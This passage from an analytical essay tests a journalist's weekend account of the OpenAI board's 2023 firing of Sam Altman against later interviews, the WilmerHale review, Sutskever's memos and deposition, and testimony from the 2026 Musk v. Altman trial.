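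Neither Musk nor Altman is a disinterested witness. Musk owned a competing AI company by the time he sued, and he wanted the court to remove Altman. Altman was defending his job. But if Altman's version is even roughly right, they were fighting over who would control OpenAI, and refusing to hand control to Musk doesn't make Altman dishonest.

One exhibit from those negotiations supports Newcomer's case better than the break-up itself. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they didn't trust his judgments during the talks, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. They asked him, "Is AGI [artificial general intelligence] truly your primary motivation?" and how it affected his political goals. Altman said in court that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. Two of his closest colleagues therefore had doubts about his motives six years before the firing, though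 they took opposite sides when it came. Such doubts can grow or fade, and these were more about what Altman wanted than whether he told the truth.

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't settle whether Altman was honest, because the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. The nine-member advisory jury reached that decision unanimously on 18 May 2026, in less than two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (WMOT, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026). The jurors never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity.

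Musk's lawyer promised an appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested this would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

### Do the break-ups show dishonesty?

Given what Newcomer knew in November 2023, his parallels between YC and OpenAI don't show very much. They are good evidence of ambition and divided attention, but the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour. A man who takes on too many jobs will annoy his partners whether or not he lies to them, and someone who wants to run the most important company in the world will probably clash with others who want the same thing.

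Newcomer also chose which cases to include. Altman had worked with hundreds of founders and investors by 2023, and many of them stayed loyal. Keith Rabois, an investor whose wedding Altman had officiated, told the Post that people found Altman polarising because he was young, successful and ambitious, and they envied him. Rabois could be expected to defend a friend, but a list made up only of failed relationships would make almost any prominent executive look bad, including Musk.

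Still, the break-ups were a fair reason not to dismiss the directors out of hand, which was the smaller of Newcomer's two requests. People who had worked closely with Altman had turned against him before, and the public had heard little about it.

Direct accusations of lying are better evidence, and one appeared the day after the essay. Geoffrey Irving, a machine learning researcher who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote that Altman was always nice to him but "lied to me on various occasions" and treated others worse. Irving used his own name, which few of Altman's critics did at the time. But he worked for a competitor, Google DeepMind, and gave no examples in his post.

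The trial produced a more specific example. Molo pointed out that Altman had told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning his indirect interest. Altman confirmed in court that he holds this interest through YC. He has said repeatedly that he has no direct stake, and he may not have thought an indirect one worth mentioning. But the senators were considering how far to trust him with a powerful technology and would probably have wanted to know about it.

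## What has come out about the board's reasons, and does it match?

The directors' reasons came out slowly over two and a half years, first in interviews and later under oath. Most of what they said fits what Newcomer's sources said that weekend. But the directors had far more evidence than the public knew, and had checked very little of it.

### Toner's interviews

Toner spoke first. According to Fortune, she told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the firing was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, but she wouldn't discuss specific incidents. She also denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down.

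She gave examples the following May, though not under oath, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said Altman had spent years withholding information from the board, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and in some cases "outright lying". Not all of her examples support the accusation of lying, which is the most serious of the three.

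Her first example was that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. That is withholding information, though Altman may not have thought the launch worth reporting, since OpenAI saw it as a research project and the underlying model had been available for months. But Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about hearing nothing beforehand, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she isn't a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this.

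Toner also said Altman hadn't told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in AI companies, while he claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name because that was quickest, and that he had no personal stake in it. Even if that's true, the directors needed to know, because the board's independence depended on who had a financial interest.

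Toner's third example was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. This would be lying only if he knew the information was wrong, and she didn't say what he had told them.

The clearest accusation of lying concerned Toner. In October 2023 she published a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, and she said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection. He did have an arguable reason to want her gone, though it wouldn't excuse lying. Sutskever later testified that he had found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and had supported her removal at one point. But the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman by then, so this episode can't have started those talks.

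### The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale finished its investigation between Toner's two interviews. The firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust led to the firing, and that the board's announcement accurately gave the directors' reasons. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers. That rules out the theory about money Newcomer mentioned in the Friday post.

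None of this settles whether Altman deserved the directors' distrust. The review confirmed that they had stated their real reason, but that doesn't mean the reason was a good one. Its conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" could mean that the directors were wrong to fire him, or only that they didn't have to.

Readers also have to take the summary on trust. It came from a committee made up of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said under oath that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

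Taylor and Summers defended the review in May 2024, after Toner and McCauley had argued in The Economist that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported that they rejected the former directors' account and called Altman "highly forthcoming". Their view carries some weight because they had worked closely with Altman for six months and knew what the investigators had found. But Altman had every reason to be careful with the new board after losing his job over candour, so their experience is weak evidence of how he treated the previous one.

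### The Sutskever memos

The next account came from Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, whose 2025 book on Altman drew on insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes a published extract as a story of accusations and shifting alliances. In October 2025, lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* questioned Sutskever under oath and asked him about sentences from the extract.

Sutskever confirmed one of the most important points, that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and a series of departures had provided it. He corrected another, saying he had expected OpenAI's employees not to feel strongly about the firing either way, rather than to cheer it.

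The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* also explains where the memos came from. Sutskever had been discussing Altman with the three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it to the three directors as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman.

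Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did many of the claims, which Sutskever hadn't checked. For example, the memo said that YC had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors", such as creating chaos and pitting people against each other. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. So the directors had already received a third-hand, much harsher version of the precedent that Newcomer reprinted on the day of the firing.

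Some of the accusations also look weaker when examined. When a lawyer asked Sutskever what Altman had lied about in an episode involving a researcher called Jakub, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman may have been deceiving them, or he may have been avoiding an argument or changed his mind.

Farrow and Marantz brought the memos wider attention in The New Yorker in April 2026. They reported that some directors saw the memos as proof that Altman couldn't be trusted in a job that "entrusted him with the future of humanity" (quoted in Semafor).

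### What the witnesses said at the trial

In May 2026 the jury in *Musk v. Altman* heard from three of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman. Toner and McCauley gave recorded testimony, and Sutskever testified in person.

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. She said the discussions began when Sutskever confided some of his concerns.

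McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had raised. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also said the board was hearing that others at OpenAI had started to copy Altman's dishonesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) took its headline from this part of the testimony.

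Murati's recorded testimony is harder to place on either side. She said Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, that he had undermined her, and that he was sometimes deceptive. Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully. Sutskever said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Both accounts could be true if Murati agreed with the complaints but not with firing Altman, or if she changed her mind when the company looked likely to collapse.

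Sutskever confirmed what he had written. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) makes his effort sound more organised than his deposition does. In the deposition, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because removing him hadn't seemed feasible. Sutskever's interests are mixed, since he runs a rival AI company but also told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose by damaging it.

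Altman denied the charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider, and he said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". When Musk's lawyer pointed out that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," Bloomberg Government reported.

### How the weekend essay compares

Newcomer made four claims about the firing that this evidence can test.

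| Claim in the weekend essay | What came out later | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No single scandal lay behind the decision | Toner testified that there was no one cause, and McCauley described several kinds of concern | Right |
| Some directors thought they couldn't oversee OpenAI because they couldn't believe Altman | Toner and McCauley testified to this distrust, and WilmerHale found that it led to the firing | Right about what the directors believed |
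| The decision had been "stewing for a while" | Sutskever had considered it for at least a year, but the directors' intensive talks took only several weeks | Right about Sutskever, less clear for the others |
| Earlier departures gave the remaining directors more voting power | Sutskever had been waiting for the majority to change | Right, and more important than Newcomer knew |

This is a good record for two days of reporting with unnamed sources. Newcomer was a little too cautious when he wrote "some members", because Toner later said that all four directors had stopped believing what Altman told them. He also described the departures as "a piece of context", but for Sutskever they made the firing possible.

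The biggest thing the essay missed was the role of OpenAI's own executives. Toner said two of them told the board in October 2023 about their experiences with Altman, spoke of "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots. She didn't name them, but Sutskever's deposition shows that he wrote the main document and that Murati supplied most of its contents. Newcomer came closest to this when he remarked that, despite the almost unanimous public support for Altman, some people were "more mixed" in private.

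Knowing this would have changed the argument that weekend. Much of the case against Altman had come from two of his most senior colleagues, though to outsiders the firing looked like a few part-time directors overruling the people who built the company. Staff complained in their letter that the directors had never provided any written evidence. Sutskever had written such evidence himself but signed the letter anyway. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

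But the same fact also weakens the directors' case, because four people who separately conclude that they can't trust someone are more persuasive than four who have read the same memo. Toner and McCauley had their own experience of Altman on the board, but they relied heavily on Sutskever for what went on inside the company, and he relied on Murati.

Newcomer also didn't know that the directors were already considering a future for OpenAI without Altman, which he had asked for in the essay's last sentence. That weekend they held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, but that practical obstacles ended the talks almost immediately.

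Many employees would probably have hated the plan. It would also have made it more awkward for Newcomer to cite Anthropic's founders as evidence against Altman, because they stood to gain control of OpenAI.

### Did existential risk have anything to do with it?

Newcomer wrote that the possibility of existential risk "amplifies" the danger of any breakdown in trust. Toner and the WilmerHale summary both later said that safety wasn't the reason for the firing, which on a quick reading seems to count against his point.

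Still, safety comes up again and again in the evidence. Toner complained of inaccurate information about safety processes, which she said made it basically impossible for the board to know how well they worked. The Sutskever memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about a safety review board, in a dispute over the model GPT-4 Turbo. (Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had only second-hand knowledge of this, and that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.)

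Murati and Sutskever also doubted that Altman was suited to lead the development of artificial general intelligence. Sutskever said he didn't think Altman was the right person to have a "finger on the button", according to Karen Hao's reporting, quoted in Fortune (2025).

The directors could have all these worries without believing that any particular product was dangerous. A chief executive who gives his board unreliable information about safety creates a problem for the board even if every product turns out to be safe. Newcomer's claim still holds because the directors presented existential risk as a reason to take their distrust more seriously, not as its cause.

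### A rushed decision

The WilmerHale finding that hurts the directors most is that they acted quickly, "without a full inquiry" and without giving Altman an opportunity to address their concerns. Newcomer was asking the public to wait for more facts before judging the directors, who hadn't done so before judging Altman.

Sutskever more or less agreed. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo had suggested that the directors talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he never discussed doing so with the other directors. He also didn't speak to Kwon, or to Diane Yoon, who had attended some of the meetings the memo described. When a lawyer asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had since learned that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

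The directors' defence is that Altman would have stopped them. Toner said that if Altman had got any inkling of their plans, he would have "pull[ed] out all the stops" to undermine the board, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Toner added that the directors had already tried to fix the problems with better procedures.

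This is a serious answer because Altman got his job back within five days even without advance warning, and a warning would have strengthened his position. Every extra interview would also have made a leak more likely.

But the need for secrecy ended when the directors announced the firing, and they still didn't publish documented examples or give Altman a hearing. They may have wanted to protect Murati, who was now interim chief executive and had supplied much of the evidence. They could have suspended Altman while an outside firm investigated. He might have rallied the staff anyway, but the public would have known what it was waiting for, and Newcomer's request for patience would have been much easier to accept.

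### What Newcomer has said since

Newcomer discussed Altman's power again in autumn 2024, on a podcast with their colleague Madeline Renbarger. In the notes for the episode, *OpenAI's 'Great Man,' AI Regulation & Drugs*, the two describe Altman as OpenAI's "strongman", strengthened by the huge sums he could raise even as "his former lieutenants continue to leave". They also ask whether OpenAI could turn out like Uber, where investors did well despite the turmoil inside the company. Newcomer had already worried about one man's power in the weekend essay, but here the focus is mostly on what it means for investors. The notes don't revisit the essay's case for the board, and it is unclear whether Newcomer has directly reassessed it elsewhere.
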